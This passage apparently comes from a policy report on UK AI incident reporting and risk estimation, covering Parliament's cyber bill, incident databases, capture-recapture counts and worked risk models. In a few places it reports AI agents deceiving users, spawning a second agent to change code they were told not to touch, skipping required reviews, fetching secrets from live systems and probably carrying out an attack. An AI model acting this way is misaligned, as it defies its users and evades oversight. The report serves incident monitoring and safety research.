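PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, had pointed out the same gap two months earlier in evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would update the UK's rules on protecting essential services from cyber attacks and failures. As introduced, it would require an operator to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and to send a report within 72 hours (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*,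 2025). The Bill has no provision for passing these reports to AISI.

PauseAI UK also objected to the Bill's criteria for a significant incident, which include how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. Suppose an AI system at a water company starts to ignore a sensor because of a pattern it picked up in training, and an engineer corrects it within ten minutes. Few customers notice, so the incident does not count as significant. Another water company may be running the same model and have no engineer on shift when the same thing happens.

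PauseAI UK proposed that an incident should count as significant if an AI system failed in a way not previously seen in that sector, even if staff prevented the harm. It also proposed requiring the government's cyber incident team to share the technical details of such incidents with AISI within 72 hours. Its case rests on the text of the Bill rather than its views about a pause, though the group has an obvious interest in drawing attention to AI failures.

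Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved the first change in committee on 5 February. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that his amendment used the group's wording. One difficulty is that operators would have to judge whether a failure is new to their sector. PauseAI UK suggested that regulators keep a shared list of known failures and that operators report whenever they are in doubt.

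### What the government proposed in October

By autumn the government had accepted part of the argument. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, said ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan (2026) said the government was also developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are involved in that work, so AISI may get incident information through it even without a formal reporting duty.

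Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, points out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plan commits the government to little. It contains no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She adds that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

The events of 2026 support her objection. The Indian organisations did not know that anyone had read their records, so a duty on them alone would have produced no reports. In the Hugging Face case, a duty on developers alone would have produced a later report, because Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government that wants to learn of incidents early needs reports from both developers and affected organisations, and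 a way to recognise when two reports describe the same incident.

Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers, which systems count as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. He also argued that companies must monitor agents as they work, or reports will keep arriving months late. His security company would gain from such a rule, but the Medicare dates support his argument. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, praised the focus on incident reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation.

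### What happened to the Bill

On 19 October, the UK government proposed an amendment on AI in the House of Lords. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and would be followed by secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Most of the practical details, including what companies would have to disclose, may therefore come after the Bill has passed.

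Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both are opinion pieces, and they could both be right, since Smith's is mainly about whom the government could question and Miller's is mainly about when it could do so.

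On either reading, the clause lets the government ask companies for information but does not require them to report incidents unprompted. If Australia had held such a power in June, it would have had no reason to use it until OpenAI got in touch in September.

MPs debated the amended Bill in late November. According to Miller, Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Near misses would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. Miller gives an example from his own company, HelmGuard, whose defences stopped an AI agent from fetching secrets from live systems. Other agents there had skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code, often 50 to 100 steps into a task. HelmGuard sells AI security, so these accounts also promote its business, but a near-miss scheme would collect events of this kind.

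The Bill also covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure, according to Mondaq. Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator that could recommend adding others, but the government has so far rejected the idea. Lord Tarassenko proposed separate amendments on statutory powers for AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology introduced the Bill, but the government has since abolished that department, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport now sponsors the Bill.

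The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much more than the Bill offers. Its report *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in UK safeguards. They include the lack of any duty to report incidents and near misses, and weak protection for whistleblowers, which also affects what a government can learn. Former employees of AI companies told the committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns.

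The committee recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules while AISI supplies technical evidence. This separation has an advantage for incident reporting, because developers might tell AISI less if it could fine them. They currently deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also notes. But AISI would again depend on another body to pass on the reports.

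A legal duty to report incidents would not guarantee many reports. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)* records an MP asking regulators about industry's concern that operators report few incidents under the existing cyber rules. A low count alone does not show whether few incidents meet the reporting threshold, operators fail to notice incidents, or operators prefer not to report them.

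### Databases built from the news

Governments can also look for incidents that companies have not reported to them. A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, which has collected cases since 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether the report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They group all reports of the same event under one number, so a fatal crash covered in 40 articles counts as one incident.

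The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, automates more of the work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news from around the world, uses language models to find articles about AI incidents, and sorts them by features such as industry and type of harm. It separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could plausibly happen. The monitor can process far more articles than a team of editors can. But a model may mistake a warning about a possible fraud for a report of a real one, or count one event twice because two newspapers describe it differently.

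Both databases are free and cover many countries. An official who wants to know whether screening software has unfairly rejected job applicants elsewhere can find examples in minutes. The databases are much weaker as warning systems. Neither could have listed the Medicare event before somebody made it public, and journalists are unlikely to hear of a near miss in a control room. Journalists also write more about famous companies, unusual harms and deaths than about a benefits system that wrongly delays 2,000 small payments.

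### Looking for misbehaviour in public posts

People often post about an AI agent's mistakes long before a journalist writes about them, if one ever does. For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), a study funded by AISI, the UK think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected about 180,000 transcripts and screenshots of AI conversations that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers used language models to help search these for cases in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's intentions or deceive the user.

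The study found nearly 700 cases. In one, a user had told an agent not to change some code, and the agent created a second agent to change it. Such cases rarely cause enough harm to reach a newspaper, so the study covers some of the near misses that reporting laws and news databases leave out. This method can also be fast, since a user may post a screenshot the same day.

The evidence for each case is weaker than in a formal report. A screenshot may be fake or leave out the instruction that explains the agent's behaviour. An agent that "admits" to deceiving its user may only be producing a plausible apology. The researchers could judge what the transcript showed but could not inspect the company's logs.

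The 700 cases make up about 0.4% of the transcripts, but the share of all conversations in which AI systems misbehave may be higher or lower. People share conversations because something surprising happened, which pushes the figure up. But most people who see an agent misbehave never post about it, and some users don't notice, which pushes it down. Enthusiasts are probably over-represented too, since a nurse or a grid engineer could lose their job for posting a screenshot from work.

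The study is most useful for showing that a type of behaviour occurs outside laboratories at all. An AISI researcher who finds ten independent accounts of agents creating other agents to get around an instruction can test for that behaviour and ask developers how often they see it in their records.

### Why a count is not a rate

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the monthly number of cases rose almost fivefold during the study. This could mean that AI systems had become more likely to misbehave, but the number of cases on any list depends on several things at once:

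listed incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the list

Suppose people use an agent for 10 million tasks in one year and 40 million in the next. The agent improves, so incidents fall from 10 per million tasks to 5. Meanwhile journalists become more interested, and the share of incidents that reach the list rises from 10% to 20%.

| | First year | Second year |
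|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share listed | 10% | 20% |
| Listed incidents | 10 | 40 |

The list grows fourfold although the agent has become twice as safe per task. The total risk has risen, because the number of people harmed has doubled, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude that the new version is more dangerous.

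The Centre's researchers checked one of these explanations, growing interest in AI scheming. Posts discussing scheming in general rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so interest probably does not account for the whole increase. Dividing the 4.9-fold growth in cases by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold. Growth in agent use, such as the fivefold rise in Codex users, could explain much of that. Nobody can tell whether misbehaviour became more common per task without knowing how many agent tasks were behind the posts.

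News databases have the same problem. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If AI use overall grew at a similar rate, the number of listed incidents per user fell. ChatGPT's growth is a rough guide at best, because many of the incidents involved deepfakes, driverless cars and other systems unrelated to ChatGPT.

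To calculate an incident rate, a government needs to know how often AI is used for the task in which the incidents occur. For wrong medical advice, it would need the number of medical questions users ask, and for mistaken payments, the number of payments agents make. Model hosts and application providers could supply many of these figures.

Delays distort recent trends too. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month, and ten become known in the same month, ten in the next and ten in the month after. At the end of June, a database would show 30 incidents for April, 20 for May and 10 for June. An official might conclude that a new rule in May had worked, although incidents were as frequent as before. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent infections, and correct for it by using past delays to estimate how many cases have yet to be reported. Analysts could do the same for AI incidents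 if the database recorded both when each incident happened and when it became known.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody has listed

Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake, with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and count how many have marks. If few do, the lake probably contains many more fish than they have caught.

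Suppose one database lists 120 AI incidents from a given year, another lists 80, and 24 incidents appear on both. The first database has found 24 of the 80 incidents on the second list, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first database has found about 30% of all incidents too. Its 120 incidents would then be 30% of the total:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

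estimated total = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

Since 24 incidents appear on both lists, the lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents. That would leave 400 − 176 = 224 incidents, more than half of the estimated total, on neither list.

The estimate is imprecise because only 24 incidents appear on both lists. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 391, with a 95% confidence interval from about 280 to 500. The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other.

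Two lists that both rely on the news break this assumption. An incident covered by a major newspaper is likely to enter both databases, while one that no journalist hears about will enter neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimate because the formula divides by the overlap.

For example, suppose that 1,000 incidents happened and 400 of them reached the news. The first database independently picks up 30% of those 400, or 120, and the second picks up 20%, or 80. They would share about 6% of the 400, which is 24. The formula would then give a total of 400, which leaves out the 600 incidents that never reached the news. Since 176 incidents are on at least one list, the formula would put the number on neither list at 224. The true number would be 824, almost four times as many.

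The estimate can be too low even for incidents that reach the news, because some receive far more coverage than others. Suppose 550 incidents reached the news, including 60 major stories. The first database has 36 of the major stories and 84 of the 490 minor ones, and the second has 24 and 56. The expected overlap is about 14 major stories and 10 minor ones, or 24 in all, so the formula again gives 400.

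Other problems push the estimate up. One database might record a "chatbot error at a Leeds clinic" and the other a "wrong dose from an AI assistant", and an analyst might not realise they are the same event. If she missed 6 of the 24 matches, the overlap would fall to 18 and the estimate would rise to 533. Two lists drawn from different sources can also overlap too little. Comparing a news database with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection of posts would probably produce a very large total, mainly because newspapers and users of X describe different kinds of event. The lists have to use the same definition of an incident and cover the same period and countries.

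If the analyst has matched the incidents carefully, the estimate of 400 from two news databases is best read as a rough minimum. To get closer to the true number, a government needs a list that does not come from journalists, most obviously confidential reports from companies. If a regulator received 80 such reports and found only 8 of them in a news database of 120 incidents, the same formula would give (120 × 80) / 8 = 1,200 incidents.

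Even company reports and news stories would not be fully independent lists of incidents, since a company may file a report because a journalist has called. A third source, such as complaints from the public, would let statisticians estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another. The regulator would also have to record the date, place and system involved in enough detail to match reports with news stories. It could do this matching without publishing any company's name.

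## Turning evidence about use into a risk estimate

Surveys, usage records, counts of agent tools and incident reports each measure part of a risk, but none shows how much harm to expect. To judge that, an analyst picks one specific way harm could happen and estimates how many organisations it could reach, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The analyst also subtracts the harm that safeguards prevent and states how reliable the result is.

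### From 400 utilities to an expected number

Suppose a country has 400 electricity and water utilities, and some use a language model to help make control-room decisions. All the figures in this example are invented. In the harm scenario, a provider sends out a faulty update, its model starts giving wrong advice, and utilities that can't run their networks by hand cut off their customers.

The scenario needs a precise definition because the probability depends on that definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm can look low for one interaction and high for all interactions in a year. A faulty update with a 10% chance of happening in a year has a chance of about 1 in 3,500 on any given day and 41% over five years.

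Next comes exposure. Of the 400 utilities, 30% use a language model in control-room decisions, 60% of those rely on the same provider, and 25% of that provider's customers have no manual fallback:

400 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 18 utilities

Each percentage has to be measured within the group left by the one before it. If 25% of all utilities lack a fallback but 40% of the main provider's customers do, the estimate should use 40%, which gives 29 utilities instead of 18.

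With a 10% chance of a faulty update each year, the expected number of utilities hit is 18 × 0.10, or 1.8 a year. The 10% is the hardest number to estimate because faulty updates are rare. A provider with a 40% yearly chance would still have about a 13% chance of going four years without one, so a short clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Analysts can combine such thin records with expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods that start from an expert's estimate and adjust it as data arrive. Suppose experts put a provider's chance of a faulty update at 10% a year, and the analyst gives that estimate the same weight as ten years of records containing one faulty update. Five similar providers then have one faulty update between them in four years, which adds 20 years of records. The combined estimate is (1 + 1)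 / (10 + 20), or 6.7% a year. The paper also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure, which would make their starting estimate too high.

To estimate the consequences, suppose each utility supplies 50,000 households and takes six hours to restore service. A faulty update would cut off 900,000 households at once. The yearly average is 90,000 households, but most years would have no outage and about one in ten would have a very large one.

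The calculation already accounts for one safeguard by excluding the main provider's 54 customers that have a manual fallback. But a documented fallback may not work in practice. If one in ten failed when operators needed it, the update would disrupt about 23 utilities instead of 18. The analyst also has to avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the 10% figure already allows for faulty updates that the provider catches in its own tests, the analyst should not reduce it again for those tests.

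| Step | Most useful evidence | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scenario | Incident and near-miss reports; past outages | Which scenarios deserve the effort |
| Estimate exposure | Regulators' surveys; model hosts' customer records | What counts as relying on a model |
| Estimate the chance of failure or misuse | Downtime records; incident reports; tests of models | Most of the figure, if the event is rare |
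| Estimate the consequences | Engineering studies; records of past power cuts | How far the failure would spread to other services |
| Subtract safeguards | Drills and inspections | Whether they would work in a real emergency |
| State confidence | Age, coverage and quality of all the evidence above | The overall rating |

The ONS survey excludes energy supply, so a UK regulator would have to ask the utilities directly for the 30% figure. Incident lists miss too many events to provide the 10% figure.

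AISI has paid for research on some of the weaker steps. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each. One, led by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and the company Emlyn Square, concerns safe AI in high-hazard environments. Another, at the University of Nottingham, is developing ways to investigate systemic AI incidents and learn from them.

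### Why one provider is worse than eighteen

Now suppose the 18 utilities use 18 different providers, each with its own 10% yearly chance of sending out a faulty update. The expected number of utilities hit is still 1.8 a year, but the pattern is completely different:

| | One shared provider | 18 independent providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number hit in a year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance that at least one is hit | 10% | 85% |
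| Chance that five or more are hit | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that all 18 are hit | 10% | 0.1¹⁸, or one in a billion billion |

Independent providers are unlikely to fail on the same day, even when several fail in the same year, so engineers from neighbouring utilities can help restore a failed network. If they restore a single network in six hours, but 18 networks that fail together take a day, the shared provider causes on average four times as many hours without supply as independent providers would.

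With two independent providers serving nine utilities each, the chance of an outage in a given year rises to 19%, but the chance that all 18 utilities are hit in the same year falls to 1%. A government that recommends a second provider therefore accepts more frequent outages in return for smaller ones. A single provider can get some of the same benefit by updating a few customers first and waiting to see whether anything goes wrong.

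Providers that seem independent may share a model or a data centre without their customers knowing. *When digital systems fail*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that disruption can spread across interdependent systems faster than existing governance can handle. An analyst who asks utilities which products they buy should therefore also ask model hosts which products they serve.

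### Which number is worth measuring better

So far the example has used exact percentages, which no real analyst would have. Suppose adoption could range from 20% to 40%, the share without a fallback from 10% to 40%, and the yearly chance of a faulty update from 5% to 20%. The share that relies on the main provider stays at 60%.

lowest: 400 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.24 utilities a year

highest: 400 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 7.68 utilities a year

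The highest figure is 32 times the lowest. Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Input that varies | Expected number a year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, 20–40% | 1.2 to 2.4 | 2 |
| No manual fallback, 10–40% | 0.7 to 2.9 | 4 |
| Yearly chance, 5–20% | 0.9 to 3.6 | 4 |

Knowing adoption exactly would still leave a 16-fold range in the risk estimate, while knowing fallbacks exactly would narrow it to eightfold. Knowing the yearly chance would help as much as knowing fallbacks, but nobody can observe that chance directly. A regulator can learn about fallbacks within months by asking utilities and watching some run a drill. Fallbacks are therefore the best thing to measure next, even though most surveys measure adoption.

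The two extremes are unlikely because they require every input to be at its lowest or highest value at once. Analysts often account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the result, usually thousands of times. If all values within each range are equally likely and the inputs vary independently, 90% of the results fall between about 0.7 and 4.7 utilities a year.

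Officials still have to choose which part of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a cautious assessor can use the upper end, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower end. Both choices are defensible, but readers can't tell which one the assessor made if the assessment gives only one number.

### How the UK compares national risks

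The UK government compares very different dangers, such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, in its National Risk Register. This is the public version of a classified assessment, and the current edition came out on 14 July 2026 (UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026)). It contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Without such a scenario for every risk, the government might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to older internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

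Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and security. The table gives the likelihood bands from the 2026 guide and examples of impact from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
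|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood of an accident is its chance of happening at least once in five years. Each likelihood band starts at five times the level of the one below, so the score can stay the same even when the estimate is very uncertain. For the faulty update, a yearly chance of 5% becomes 23% over five years, which scores 4. Yearly chances of 10% and 20% become 41% and 67%, which both score 5.

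For attacks, the period is only two years, because malicious threats change faster. If the update were a criminal's attack rather than a mistake, the same 10% yearly chance would become 19% over two years and score 4. Anyone comparing the two on the register's chart could wrongly conclude that the attack was less likely in any given year.

Officials also estimate the likelihood of attacks differently, weighing an attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the government's ranking of security threats for assuming that anyone can reliably predict which threats will become real (Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’*). The criticism is stronger for attacks than for accidents, because attackers can change their plans in response to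 defences.

The impact score depends heavily on how officials write the scenario. If a six-hour outage costs £50 per household, one that cuts off 900,000 households costs £45 million and scores 2 for economic cost. A reasonable worst case might instead affect 38 utilities for three days in January. Its impact would be much greater and its likelihood lower, so the 41% would no longer apply.

The government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually causes damage, and assesses it separately from the sudden emergencies in the register. Departments must still show how AI could worsen those emergencies. The register's 2026 edition adds an entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024 and is the closest entry to the utilities example. The guide's chart seems to put its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact at 4. Infosecurity Magazine's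 *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports ranges of 1% to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact. The official estimate is therefore about as uncertain as the invented one.

This method works better for a faulty update than for emotional dependence on chatbots, which has no clear start and may harm people slowly for years. AISI could adapt the register's method to sudden AI failures, as the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) does for health hazards.

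### Putting a probability into words

UK intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says this avoids making judgements look too precise, since most do not rest on quantitative data. To keep the words consistent, analysts use a scale called the Probability Yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
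|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The faulty update is rated "highly unlikely" in the next year but a "realistic possibility" in the next five, so these terms mean little without a time period. Their definitions also vary slightly between documents. A 7% chance is "highly unlikely" in the 2025 register, where the term covers 5–25%, but falls in a gap between two terms on the yardstick.

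Analysts add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. The rating reflects how good the information is, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also tell them to identify their most important sources and any critical gaps, and to report significant disagreements between departments that they cannot resolve.

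An assessment of the utilities might say that a faulty update is highly unlikely to disrupt about 18 of them at once in the next 12 months. It might add that confidence is low because few utilities have tested their fallbacks. This helps a minister by identifying something the government can fix. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that saying the evidence is weak helps officials decide whether to gather more, and does not mean that the assessors worked badly.

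### Models that put numbers on AI risk

For decades, engineers have multiplied chains of probabilities, as in the utilities example. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke nuclear accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* why this is harder for frontier AI. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

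Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. One is to build scenarios and estimate the risk of each, and the other is to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. For instance, the chance that an intruder steals data depends on whether the intruder has got in. Analysts can update the network with new test results or incidents, but they need many probabilities that experts find hard to estimate.

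The most detailed attempt so far concerns cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, such as phishing and attacks on infrastructure. They express each as a Bayesian network with four main factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then considered one scenario, in which criminals lock a smaller company's files and demand a ransom. They estimated how the factors would change if an AI system could solve particular test problems, discussed their estimates and then revised them. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates for this scenario alone, so the team also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for all nine scenarios.

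The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, but the estimation method may explain part of the fall. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the rare, very costly attacks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers many more kinds of harm in less detail. It reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the two sets of answers gives a rough estimate of how much the experts think such efforts could reduce the risks. This breadth is useful to governments because Jackson and colleagues focus on cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, and leave out job losses and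 bias. None of these works replaces a calculation specific to control rooms.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A figure such as 1.8 utilities a year can look like a measurement even though much of it is opinion, and a minister who sees only the result may trust it too much. Murray and colleagues accept part of this objection and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

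In their comparison of human and simulated experts, the two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Once the model had multiplied the factors together, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

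Agreement between experts is also weak evidence if they share the same sources. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among language models and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers. A panel of simulated experts could therefore produce a reassuringly narrow range that leaves out most of the human disagreement.

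Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see where they disagree. Two experts who both call the utilities' risk "serious" may not notice that one assumes 10% of utilities lack a fallback and the other assumes 40%. If they write down these figures, they know what to check. Verbal estimates can also be less precise than numbers, since "remote chance" covers both 0.1% and 5%, a 50-fold difference.

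A very uncertain estimate can also be good enough for a decision. Suppose a utility would spend £100,000 a year to keep its staff trained to run the network by hand, and an outage would cost its customers £2.5 million. If the yearly chance of an outage is between 5% and 20%, the expected yearly loss is between £125,000 and £500,000. Training that works is worth its cost whenever the chance exceeds 4%, so the analyst does not need a more precise estimate to decide.

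The reply is convincing when analysts publish their inputs and ranges, and much weaker when a single total reaches a minister without them.

### Telling AI's effect from harm that would have happened anyway

People committed fraud and control-room operators made mistakes before they had AI, so a government cannot attribute to AI every harm in which someone used it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it.

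Suppose that without AI, criminals would make 500 attacks a year, 4% would succeed, and each success would cost victims £200,000, for a total of £4 million. With AI, they make 720 attacks and 5% succeed, which raises the total to £7.2 million. AI has therefore added £3.2 million. An official who attributed all the damage from AI-assisted attacks to AI would estimate its effect at £7.2 million, more than twice the correct figure.

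Nobody can observe what the same criminals or utilities would have done without AI, so analysts have to estimate it. One way is to use a comparison group. Suppose the 120 utilities that use a language model in control-room decisions all adopted it at the start of this year, and the other 280 have not adopted one:

| | Outages last year | Outages this year | Change per utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 utilities that adopted a model | 60 (0.50 each) | 66 (0.55 each) | +0.05 |
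| 280 utilities that did not | 168 (0.60 each) | 154 (0.55 each) | −0.05 |

Outages fell at the utilities that didn't adopt the model, perhaps because of milder weather. If outages at the adopters would have fallen by the same amount without the model, it added 0.10 outages per adopter, or 12 in all. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing the two groups this year alone would suggest that the model had no effect, since both average 0.55 outages, and comparing the adopters only with their own previous year would suggest six extra outages.

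The estimate of 12 assumes that outages in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the model. But the adopters may have bought the model because they were losing experienced staff, which would have caused more outages anyway. The analyst can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The estimate could also be due to chance. If outages happen independently of one another, its standard error is about 14, so these figures do not show that the model had any effect.

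Timing can give much stronger evidence when a failure is sudden. If wrong advice starts within minutes of an update, only at the utilities that received it, and stops when the provider withdraws it, few other explanations remain. Timing is less helpful for slow changes. If loneliness rises over the same five years as use of AI companions, many other things will also have changed, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

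Experiments deal with such differences by assigning people at random. A regulator could not ethically risk real blackouts, but it could put operators in a simulator and give half of them a model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose operators make a dangerous error in 8% of emergencies with the model and 5% without it. The model accounts for the additional 3 percentage points, or about three in eight of the errors made with it. An investigator looking at one real error still could not tell whether the model caused it. Error rates in a simulator may also differ from those in real emergencies, because operators may check the model's advice less carefully when they know no one can be hurt, or more carefully because someone is watching.

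In live systems, a provider could randomise the order in which customers receive an update, as long as every customer has a working fallback. The customers still waiting would form a fair comparison group, and a fault would reach only some customers before someone noticed it.

All these methods estimate a net effect, which can be zero even when AI causes serious harm. A model might prevent ten outages in cities by detecting worn equipment early and cause ten in rural areas where its data are poor. An assessment should report both figures, since rural customers don't benefit from the outages prevented in cities.

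## Monitoring AI in the financial system

UK financial regulators have much stronger powers to monitor AI than AISI does. They know which firms work in their sector and can demand information from them. Since July 2026 they have also overseen some of the cloud companies that those firms depend on.

### The survey of banks, insurers and other firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms about their use of AI roughly every two years. The Bank is the UK's central bank, and the FCA regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. They published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

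The survey was voluntary, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, noted in July that it was open to all firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. A response rate means little when any firm in the industry can volunteer, and firms with an AI strategy to describe were probably keener to take part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

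The table compares the new results with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which also gives figures for 2022. Some of the 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A system is highly material if the firm itself rates it as important to its business, finances or customers.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
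|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems from third parties | – | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | Above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The rise from 75% to 86% is weaker evidence of growth in AI use than it looks, because different firms answered and the regulators changed the scope of the questions. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of firms that run market infrastructure such as exchanges. If respondents were split evenly between these two groups, the overall figure would be 76%. Raising the share of insurers to three-quarters would increase it to 85.5%, even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

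General business surveys give much lower figures. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* of July 2026 cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. That survey probably reached many more small firms.

The figures for AI systems depend heavily on a few large respondents. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. If two of those ten replaced their own software with a supplier's product, the 53% in the table could change noticeably even if the other 194 firms changed nothing.

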